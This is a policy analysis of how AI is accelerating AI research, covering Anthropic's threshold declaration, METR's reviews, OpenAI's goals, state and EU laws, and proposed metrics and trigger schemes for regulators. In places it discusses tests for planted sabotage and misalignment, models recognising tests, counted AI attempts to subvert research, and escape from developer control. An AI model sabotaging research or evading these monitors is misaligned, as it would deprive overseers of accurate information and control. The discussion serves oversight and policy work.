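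METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found that the company had plausibly crossed its "early warning threshold" by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before serious danger.

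Meanwhile, Anthropic's published estimates were rising. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 in a later one for a Haiku model. Both figures are lower than the estimate in the private August report. The 1.7 came from the capability index, which can show an acceleration only after the faster research has produced better models.

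Anthropic's filings changed more quickly. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, the company had still not designated any current model as exceeding it. Four days later, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation and had not seen the unredacted findings.

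On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the next day's filing, it declared the threshold met. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first was about one model and the second was about the company's overall pace and its expectations for future models. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's list of redacted material includes such forecasts, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

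If Anthropic did cross the threshold by July 15, it took almost four months to declare that it had. At twice the old pace, its models would have made nearly eight months of ordinary progress in that time. The option to act on expectations exists to prevent this kind of delay, but Anthropic used it only after the evidence had been close to the threshold for months.

### What the declaration changed

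The declaration did not stop any training or delay any release. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Under its policy, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats from staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, and alignment tests that examine its models' internal workings and try to provoke bad behaviour.

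Anthropic has already completed some of the planned work. One goal was to become better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on October 6, about three months early. This is useful protection against misuse, but it does little to slow research or help people understand it.

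When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it had not yet settled how to respond to the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan for a new policy on how fast development should go, due 66 days after that declaration. Flood planners choose a response in advance and set a trigger early enough to carry it out, whereas Anthropic reached its trigger while still working out part of its response.

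The company did give one assurance about automated research. 杨 reports that the company has no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. It was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. The assurance would be stronger if the company set a test for "substantial", since people can approve an agent's proposals without understanding them.

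### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own metrics, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month, which it had set a year earlier (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The company defined this as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction".

The claim is believable because the definition is modest, with no required success rate, task length or baseline. A month later, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, which might be a good result for a human intern. An agent that needs a person to define each task and correct it along the way could also meet the definition.

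Reaching this goal does not by itself cross either of OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds. An intern falls far short of the superhuman research scientist described at the Critical level. The High level is harder to rule out. An intern is less skilled than a mid-career engineer, but a researcher who runs dozens of agents at once might get as much help from them as from one good engineer. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare what researchers achieve now with what they achieved in 2024, which agents' working hours don't measure. Kahn mentions that the company had just rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, but does not mention an equivalent rating for self-improvement.

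OpenAI's next goal is much closer to the limit it has set. By March 2028, it wants an automated researcher that can set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If that system were better than human scientists, it would reach the Critical level, at which OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

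### A company as judge of its own trigger

Anthropic has strong reasons to want automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share filing as a plan to succeed through recursive self-improvement and a warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Such a company might be slow to see its own progress as a danger. But that progress also impresses investors, and Anthropic's chief executive has been calling for the industry to slow down, so the company also had reasons to announce the threshold early. Outsiders can't tell from these incentives alone which way they would bias the company's judgement.

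A company that decides whether it has crossed its own threshold can also change that threshold. Anthropic issued three new versions of its policy between late April and early July 2026. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold if they cross it without obvious harm, and to act as if they had crossed one if a model clearly poses the danger that threshold was meant to catch. He accepts that companies must be able to relax rules that prove too strict, since otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he objects to relaxing them when a company is about to cross a threshold, because that defeats the purpose of agreeing on a response in advance.

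Anthropic may have found it easier to be candid because its declaration brought no pause or fine. If a regulator attached a costly duty to the same threshold, a company with an estimate of 1.97 would have a strong incentive to report it as below 2. A threshold that works as a voluntary warning may therefore fail as a legal trigger unless someone outside the company makes the estimate.

Outside review has improved the public record, though slowly. In May, METR wrote that the evidence in the February report was not enough to establish that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk. METR's November review corrected the impression left by "not yet by a factor of 2" 83 days after Anthropic published the phrase. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not.

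METR's independence was also limited. Its staff did not ask for or receive access to Anthropic's unreleased models. They controlled their own conclusions, but Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. Publishing details that help other companies speed up is a real danger if the aim is to avoid a race, but that danger doesn't apply to showing the evidence to a government in confidence.

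Chan and Huamani note that information about AI's risks has come mainly from the companies, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Pachocki, of OpenAI, has instead called for all three companies' frameworks to become mandatory, and for auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessors, so that they can monitor its main metrics. If their agreements let them publish the results, these evaluators could report that a threshold had been crossed without waiting for Anthropic to declare it.

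## Can regulators see these signs in time?

The best evidence about automated AI research is inside the companies doing it. Public benchmarks show what models can do, but as Anthropic points out, they can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development. Outside tests also tend to come late. Kinniment and colleagues based their November results on public models, although Anthropic already had newer ones in-house. A regulator therefore depends on what the companies disclose and when.

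### From the lab to the regulator

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), twelve days after OpenAI published its own. The record ends with three models that Anthropic had not released, dated August, September and November, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

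Outsiders first saw the August model's loss three to four months after the date on the chart. At twice the old pace, that delay covers what used to be six to eight months of progress. METR had plotted some internal models' capability scores a month earlier. Mowshowitz accepts that without those scores, the evidence could still fit a single jump.

Brinsa considers the day most of Anthropic's staff get access to a model one of the most useful dates METR obtained. From then on, staff can use the model to help build its successor, even if Anthropic never releases the model. A regulator who counts time only from a model's release misses this period of internal use.

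Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up shows where delays arise. The table tracks that estimate from July 15, the cut-off date for the models in the company's August risk report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since July 15 |
|---|---|---|
| July 15 | Anthropic has the models that the report will cover | 0 |
| August 12 | METR's staff start work inside the company | 28 |
| August 14 | Anthropic tells the public that the speed-up is "not yet" a factor of 2 | 30 |
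| November 5 | METR tells the public that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by July | 113 |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold | 118 |

None of these steps was a report to an AI regulator. Anthropic made the November filing to the US securities regulator because it was preparing to sell shares. An official with no private source could have learned of METR's estimate from AP (2026), which covered it the same day. The longest delay was between Anthropic's report and METR's correction of it.

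The same reporting delay leaves regulators further behind as progress speeds up. If information arrives *d* months late while progress runs at *s* times its old pace, the regulator is behind by *s* × *d* months of progress at the old pace. A three-month delay puts the regulator six months behind when *s* is 2, and 15 months behind when *s* is 5. A reporting schedule that legislators thought reasonable at the old pace can therefore become too slow.

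### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a learn-as-we-go law, meant to produce evidence for later rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and government bodies can check what the companies claim. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the dilemma behind the law, which is that early rules might entrench bad policy, while late ones could leave people exposed to serious risks.

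SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with "greater than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations". Its most extensive requirements apply to frontier model developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

Unusually, SB 53 covers models that a company has not released. Chan and colleagues note that a company's framework must describe its approach to "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". Companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so the office may have known more about Anthropic last summer than the public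 did. But if staff start using a model the day after the company sends a summary, the company might not report it for three months.

The larger gap is in what counts as a catastrophic risk. The law limits the term to dangers such as help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. The harm must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Faster research is not on the list, so a company could double its pace of progress and have nothing to report unless its own assessment linked the doubling to one of these dangers.

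Even actual incidents can fall outside the law. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI's systems. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act also applies to large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028. All three state laws rely mainly on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

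New York's deadline is short, but it starts when an incident occurs, and a steady rise in AI's share of research is not an incident. Audits could reveal such a rise, though not soon. California is also setting up a scheme to certify AI auditors, but the scheme's registry need not be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow more than a hundredfold before then.

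The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider, which addresses the problem more directly than anything in SB 53.

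The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. On a plain reading, a company could build a model solely for its own researchers and never have to report it to the Commission. California's rules cover internal use but not the pace of research. The EU's code of practice mentions automated research, but the Act mostly applies to products.

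None of the four laws requires a company to report how much of its research AI does, how often its agents succeed without help, how much of its code nobody has read, how it divides its chips between uses, or how fast its models are improving. A regulator might find some of these figures in a safety framework or an audit, but only if the company has chosen to track them.

### Why computation is a poor cut-off

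Legislators chose computation because developers know roughly how much a training run will need before they start it. Test scores are available only afterwards, and people can argue about what they mean. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that frontier laws largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the route to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning models. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It doesn't count the computation used to run a finished model, even if a company has thousands of copies working as researchers.

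Kaplan's December article exposed a more basic weakness in California's SB 53, which would not count most of the Claude models released in 2026 as frontier models. Those models took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. 机器之心 adds that they include some models that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes post-training, so it is directly comparable with California's cut-off.

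Anthropic itself is probably still covered, because one model above the line is enough to make a company a frontier developer. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks that Mythos and Fable used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and perhaps Opus 5.5 as well. Europe's lower cut-off should catch more of the range. The bigger concern is what happens next, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for the same capability. If that amount halves every *h* months, a model that once needed *C*<sub>0</sub> operations will need only *C* after

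*t* = *h* log<sub>2</sub>(*C*<sub>0</sub>/*C*).

With *h* at 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take 10<sup>25</sup> in 15 months, which is at Europe's cut-off and far below California's. If algorithmic progress becomes 2.5 times as fast, which a doubling of overall progress might require, the same drop will take six months. So a fixed cut-off goes out of date fastest when AI research is accelerating, which is when regulators most need it.

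The laws allow for revision. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. At the recent pace, the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold in a year. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. backslashN worries more about international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need only smaller ones.

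Computation is still worth tracking. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a regulator may learn more from how a company divides its chips between research and customers than from the size of any one training run.

### Fourteen measures companies could report

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for automated research, in four groups. The last column of the table lists the limitations they describe and some fairly obvious ways to exploit the metrics.

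| Group | Metric | What it could catch | How it could mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. Scores on AI research tasks | Ability to do research, before companies rely on it | Publishing only flattering scores; test questions leaking into training data |
| Experimental | 2. AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Choosing tasks that favour one side, or weak human participants |
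| Experimental | 3. Planted sabotage | Whether oversight would catch an AI told to subvert research | Planting only crude sabotage |
| Experimental | 4. Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive or sabotage | Training on the tests; models recognising them |
| Experimental | 5. Computation needed for a fixed score | Pace of algorithmic progress | Choosing a benchmark on which efficiency is rising slowly |
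| Survey | 6. Staff views on productivity | Where AI helps most | Leading questions; hand-picked respondents |
| Survey | 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Who really decides on training runs and releases | Staff playing down AI's role |
| Operational | 8. How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to directing AI | Relabelling activities |
| Operational | 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Review falling behind | Defining defects narrowly; checking less |
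| Operational | 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Growing need for oversight | Weak monitoring, which finds fewer attempts |
| Organisational | 11. Number and performance of researchers | Fewer people doing, or checking, the work | Moving staff between job categories |
| Organisational | 12. Computation by use | Chips moving to AI researchers | Labelling research as customer service |
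| Organisational | 13. Computation's share of research spending | Machines replacing labour | Moving costs between budgets |
| Organisational | 14. What AI may do without approval | Autonomy that the company has formally granted | Rules that differ from practice |

The experimental metrics can give the earliest warning, because a company can test a model before putting it to work. Metric 5 comes closest to directly measuring algorithmic progress, but larger training runs can inflate it. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. So a company that only trained bigger models could appear to have found better methods.

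The survey on high-stakes decisions would cost little and could fill a gap in the existing data. Each time managers approved a large training run, they would record whether AI had proposed the options, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. Their answers would help show when human approval had become a formality. Researchers might understate AI's part to protect their reputations, so the answers would need checking against the agents' logs.

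A good score on the operational metrics can result from weak monitoring. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more attempts at subversion than one that barely looks, and if regulators punished high counts, companies would have a reason to look less. Defect counts also depend on how closely the work is checked. Chan and colleagues propose reporting defects separately by level of review, which helps distinguish better work from weaker checking.

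The organisational metrics mostly come from records that companies already keep, but they are ambiguous on their own. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on research staff and $6 billion on computation, so computation's share is 75%. If it doubles its spending on computation to train a larger model, the share rises to 86% without any new automation. Metric 12 would show whether the extra computation went to that training run or to AI systems doing research.

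Companies are most willing to share the least informative figures. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark scores and staff surveys as low in commercial sensitivity, but rate AI's part in major decisions and the use of computation as high. They therefore suggest that governments collect four metrics (7, 10, 12 and 13) in confidence. They add that governments might collect these only as industry-wide totals, which would ease companies' fears but could hide a speed-up at a single company. If one of four equal companies doubled its pace and the others stayed the same, the average pace would rise by only 25%.

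Most of these metrics also lag behind the automation they measure. Chan and colleagues warn that the metrics might hardly change when AI takes over the last human task holding back progress.

A regulator would also need to know that the reported numbers are accurate, since a company that feared intervention could understate its automation. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a system that might be used to check metric 12. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the hours used, the type of work, the user and the model, and then publish the totals. In their example, capabilities research normally takes 66% of a company's computation, and 20% under an agreed slowdown. They concede that basic logs would not stop a company determined to cheat, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. With that margin, a regulator could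 tell 20% from 66% but could not detect a small shift.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently begun working inside two of the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed scope of work. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

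These arrangements could remove much of the delay between a measurement and outside scrutiny. But METR is in a weaker position than bank examiners, who work for a public authority that can order a bank to change course. METR works under an agreement with the company it examines, and its findings reach officials mainly through publication. If OpenAI asked for a two-month delay in publication while progress ran at twice the old pace, officials would fall further behind by what used to be four months of progress.

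METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter. Brinsa writes that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help competitors move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which a regulator would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

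METR was allowed to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence it could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

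A confidential report to government would not need redactions. California could ask for the speed-up estimate and the evidence behind it along with the summaries its Office of Emergency Services already receives, but it would need staff who could interpret them.

OpenAI's Pachocki has called for mandatory safety frameworks, which would go further than voluntary agreements. Because OpenAI's framework covers AI self-improvement, tracking progress towards RSI would become a legal duty. For now, OpenAI can change what it tracks or stop publishing it.

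Congress could act sooner. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see METR's full report and find out what the company's leaders know. A subpoena needs no new law and would let Congress see the redacted material. But it would produce evidence from one company at one time, and measuring a change of pace requires comparable figures from several dates.

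## Which readings should end the learn-as-we-go approach?

Even with timely figures, a regulator would have to decide what value to act on. Bodkin and colleagues point out that metrics of automated research do not determine that value, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what values of its published figures would make it limit its own work. A regulator can start from how long governments take to respond, and work out how much faster AI progress can get before that response would be too slow.

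### How far AI gets before a rule takes effect

Recent laws suggest a response time, *R*, of about two years. In California, Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September and signed SB 53 a year later, which took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill was introduced. New York's RAISE Act will take effect 22 months after legislators introduced it in March 2025. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later. These counts leave out the time spent noticing a problem and drafting a bill, so two years is probably optimistic for a new law.

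If AI progresses at *s* times its old pace during the response, *s* × *R* years of progress at the old pace will pass before the rule takes effect. With METR's main estimate for Anthropic, 1.9, and a two-year response, that is

1.9 × 2 = 3.8 years.

A rule written for today's models would first apply to models nearly four years further on, by the old standard.

This assumes that the pace stays at 1.9. If it doubles every year from there, the total is

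∫<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup> 1.9 × 2<sup>*t*</sup> *dt* = 1.9 × (2<sup>2</sup> − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 8.2 years.

Two-thirds of that progress would come in the second year, when legislators might think they had nearly finished.

The yearly doubling is an extrapolation from about one year at one company. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But a shortage of chips could slow research, and Google DeepMind has reported no speed-up. If *s* stays at 1.4, METR's figure when it included all developers, the total is only 2.8 years.

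### From response time to a trigger

If progress becomes *s* times as fast, the warning time also shrinks, from *L* to *L*/*s*. Learn-as-we-go regulation fails once the warning time is no longer than the response time, *R*, which happens when *s* reaches *L*/*R*. With three years of warning at the old pace and a two-year response, it fails when progress is 1.5 times as fast.

If the pace is still rising, the trigger has to be lower, because progress will speed up further while the government responds. The last two columns of the table are based on three years of warning.

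| Response time | Years of old-pace progress before a rule applies, if *s* stays at 1.9 | The same, if *s* doubles yearly from 1.9 | Trigger if the pace is steady | Trigger if the pace doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.95 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 year | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 3.8 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 years | 7.6 | 41 | 0.75 | 0.1 |

A trigger below 1 means the government should have started before progress sped up at all. If the government takes two years to respond and the pace of progress doubles every year, even the first sign of acceleration comes too late.

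If the pace is steady, cutting the response time from two years to six months raises the trigger from 1.5 to 6. So a government that prepares its powers early can wait for much stronger evidence before using them. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend making preparations in advance and activating them as evidence emerges.

Nobody has measured *L*, and it surely differs between dangers. *R* differs too, because a response can involve more than passing a law. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attacks and defences. In biology, AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to each patient.

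### What each mistake would cost

A regulator can act on an acceleration that isn't real, or miss one that is. Suppose a false alarm costs *C*<sub>F</sub>, a missed change costs *C*<sub>M</sub>, and *p* is the probability that the true speed-up factor is above the trigger. Acting has the lower expected cost when *p* *C*<sub>M</sub> > (1 − *p*) *C*<sub>F</sub>, which means

*p* > *C*<sub>F</sub> / (*C*<sub>F</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>).

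If acting on a false alarm would be as bad as missing a real acceleration, the regulator should act once the acceleration is more likely than not. If missing it would be nine times as bad, a 10% chance is enough.

This changes the reading at which a regulator should act. The next table assumes that the learn-as-we-go approach fails at 1.5 and that the standard error is 0.3, slightly less than METR's confidence interval implies.

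| Relative cost of the mistakes | Probability needed | Reading at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a change is nine times as bad | 10% | 1.1 |
| Missing a change is three times as bad | 25% | 1.3 |
| Equally bad | 50% | 1.5 |
| A false alarm is three times as bad | 75% | 1.7 |
| A false alarm is nine times as bad | 90% | 1.9 |

On these assumptions, a reading of 1.9 would justify acting even if a false alarm were nine times as bad as missing a real change. A reading of 1.4 would justify acting only if missing a real change were at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

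A false alarm could delay medical treatments and other benefits. Chan, Winter and colleagues also warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. And the alarm might come from a company that gains by raising it. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR's heavily redacted report appeared shortly before a share sale in which Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may pay more for a company that is speeding up.

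A false alarm is usually easier to undo than a missed acceleration. About six months of new models should show whether an acceleration has lasted, so restrictions that expire after six months would limit the damage from a false alarm. A government that misses a real acceleration may not get another chance to respond. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That may well be wrong, but if it is roughly right, a law that takes two years will arrive too late.

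A false alarm costs little if the regulator only asks a company for monthly figures, but it could cost billions of dollars if the regulator stops the company's research. The regulator should therefore set a low trigger for monitoring and a higher one for restrictions.

### Which indicators would make good triggers?

A good trigger moves early, is easy to measure, is hard to game and is closely linked to the pace of AI progress. No available indicator does well on all four. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and many are debatable.

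| Indicator | Lead time | Measurability | Resistance to gaming | Link to acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code | Good, but nearly at its ceiling | Fair | Poor | Weak |
| Code merged per engineer | Good | Good | Poor | Weak |
| Staff reports of productivity | Fair | Poor | Poor | Weak |
| Outside tests of research skill | Good | Good until models saturate them | Fair | Fair |
| Share of research that AI leads | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
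| Computation used by AI researchers | Fair | Good, with audited logs | Fair | Fair |
| Growth of a capability index | Poor | Fair | Fair | Strong |
| Computation needed to reach a fixed loss | Poor | Good, inside the company | Fair | Strong |

The indicators most closely linked to acceleration are the last to change, because faster research must first produce better methods or models. The earliest indicators can mislead. For example, a trigger based on the share of code written by AI could go off at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although only Anthropic has reported faster progress.

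Staff surveys are even harder to use. In METR's survey, the same technical workers, answering about the same work, gave a median answer of 3 for speed but medians of at most 2 for value. A trigger set at 2.5 would have gone off for the speed question but not for the value questions.

Chan and colleagues recommend using metrics in combination, since each can make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, they would be especially concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work.

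Requiring two indicators to agree can reduce both missed accelerations and false alarms. Suppose each of three indicators catches a real acceleration 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires any two to agree will catch about 90% of real accelerations and give a false alarm about 10% of the time. Requiring all three to agree would almost eliminate false alarms but miss about half of real accelerations.

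The benefit disappears if all three indicators share a flaw. If a company has trained its models to pass three benchmarks, the results would agree and still be wrong. A regulator should therefore use indicators that come from different data and, where possible, different people.

### An illustrative scheme with three tiers

The scheme below is an illustration, not a published proposal. It uses three readings for each company and converts each into the speed-up it might produce:

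- **Pace of progress.** An outside evaluator estimates the speed-up factor from a capability index.
- **Research work.** If AI leads a share *p* of the company's research, and that work takes almost no time, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/(1 − *p*).
- **Research skill.** An outside test such as TasteVal measures how much less computation the company's best model needs than a human expert. A model that needs half as much could double what the company learns from its chips.

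A tier begins when at least two of the three readings reach its value.

| Tier | Speed-up | Share of research that AI leads | Reason for the value | What begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 1.2 | 17% | The response is cheap, so the trigger is one standard error below the next tier's | Monthly confidential reports |
| Prepared powers | 1.5 | 33% | Three years of warning, and two years to pass a law | Legislation, hiring and draft orders |
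| Change of posture | 2 | 50% | Powers now exist, so the response takes one year, but the pace may double in that year | Duties that no longer wait for evidence of harm |

Anthropic is the only company with published figures for all three readings. Its pace of progress was 1.9 in METR's main estimate. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August, which converts to 1.35. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on TasteVal. Two readings are above 1.5 but only one is above 2, so Anthropic would be in the "prepared powers" tier. Legislators would be writing the powers now, but the regulator would not yet use them.

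That verdict depends on the assumptions. In the next table, the second-highest of the three readings decides the verdict, except where all three must agree.

| Change to the assumptions | Deciding reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | Prepared powers |
| METR's pace estimate with all developers, 1.4 | 1.4 | Closer monitoring |
| TasteVal score at the bottom of its confidence interval, 1.15 | 1.35 | Closer monitoring |
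| All three readings must agree | 1.35 | Closer monitoring |
| AI leads 50% of research | 2.0 | Change of posture |
| Two years of warning instead of three | 1.9 | Change of posture |
| Six years of warning instead of three | 1.9 | No tier |

The length of the warning, *L*, affects the verdict most. Increasing it from two years to six changes the verdict from the highest tier to no tier, and there is far less evidence about *L* than about the pace of progress. Research on how far ahead of harm warnings have come in cybersecurity or biology might therefore help a regulator more than a more precise estimate of *s*.

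The verdict could also change soon even if the assumptions stay the same. The 26% figure dates from August, and Chan, Winter and colleagues put the share at 1% in March. If the share has since reached 50%, Anthropic would be in the highest tier even if its pace of progress were still 1.9.

Applying the scheme to each company separately could restrict one company while its rivals carried on. But an industry average could hide a company that was far ahead, and one company is enough to build a dangerous model. The larger practical problem is that a regulator could not place OpenAI or Google DeepMind in any tier without figures that neither has published.

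### Lines that others have proposed

In *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, finds broad agreement that RSI is a security risk but, again, no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. With an initial grant of $875,000, it plans to work with developers, evaluators and governments on thresholds and procedures for stepping up the response. The institute expects RSI to build up through many compounding improvements instead of one breakthrough, which makes it harder to set any single threshold.

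In the project's first article (*Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*), Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A line based on configurations would depend on how a company had set up its AI systems, so a regulator could apply it before any speed-up had appeared in the models.

A Chinese proposal sets its thresholds in a similar way. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026) is a commentary from the Economic Observer newspaper, not government policy. It compares the usual approach to AI safety to raising a dam a little each time the water rises, and argues that RSI could make the water rise too suddenly. It proposes five levels of regulation.

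| Level | What AI does | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolate the system and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limit its access to resources and submit to outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | Obtain a special licence and accept continuous audits |
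| 5 | Achieves full RSI | Avoid unsupervised development, and run experiments only under the highest security and joint international evaluation |

Four "gates" would keep AI from running the whole self-improvement loop by itself. They would limit its authority to modify systems, control its use of key resources, stop one system from both making and judging a change, and require human approval for every major change. The commentary criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for focusing on model capabilities and catastrophic risks without regulating the separate steps of the loop.

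These levels would be easier to explain to a legislature than a speed-up factor, but companies could still argue over which level they had reached. Claude leads only 26% of Anthropic's research, which suggests level 3. Yet in over 90% of the work it does at least large parts of the task, which could count as carrying out most of the process and put Anthropic at level 4. Whether the company needed a special licence would depend on what "carries out" means.

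*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online post, argues that independent evaluators, not AI companies, should decide when a model has crossed a line. It tentatively proposes a halt once AI can write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It assumes such a paper would take a good researcher about two months without AI, or roughly 350 hours at 40 hours a week. If models can now complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours, and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 350 hours in about 11 months. A law that takes two years to pass would then come too late, even if legislators started on it today.

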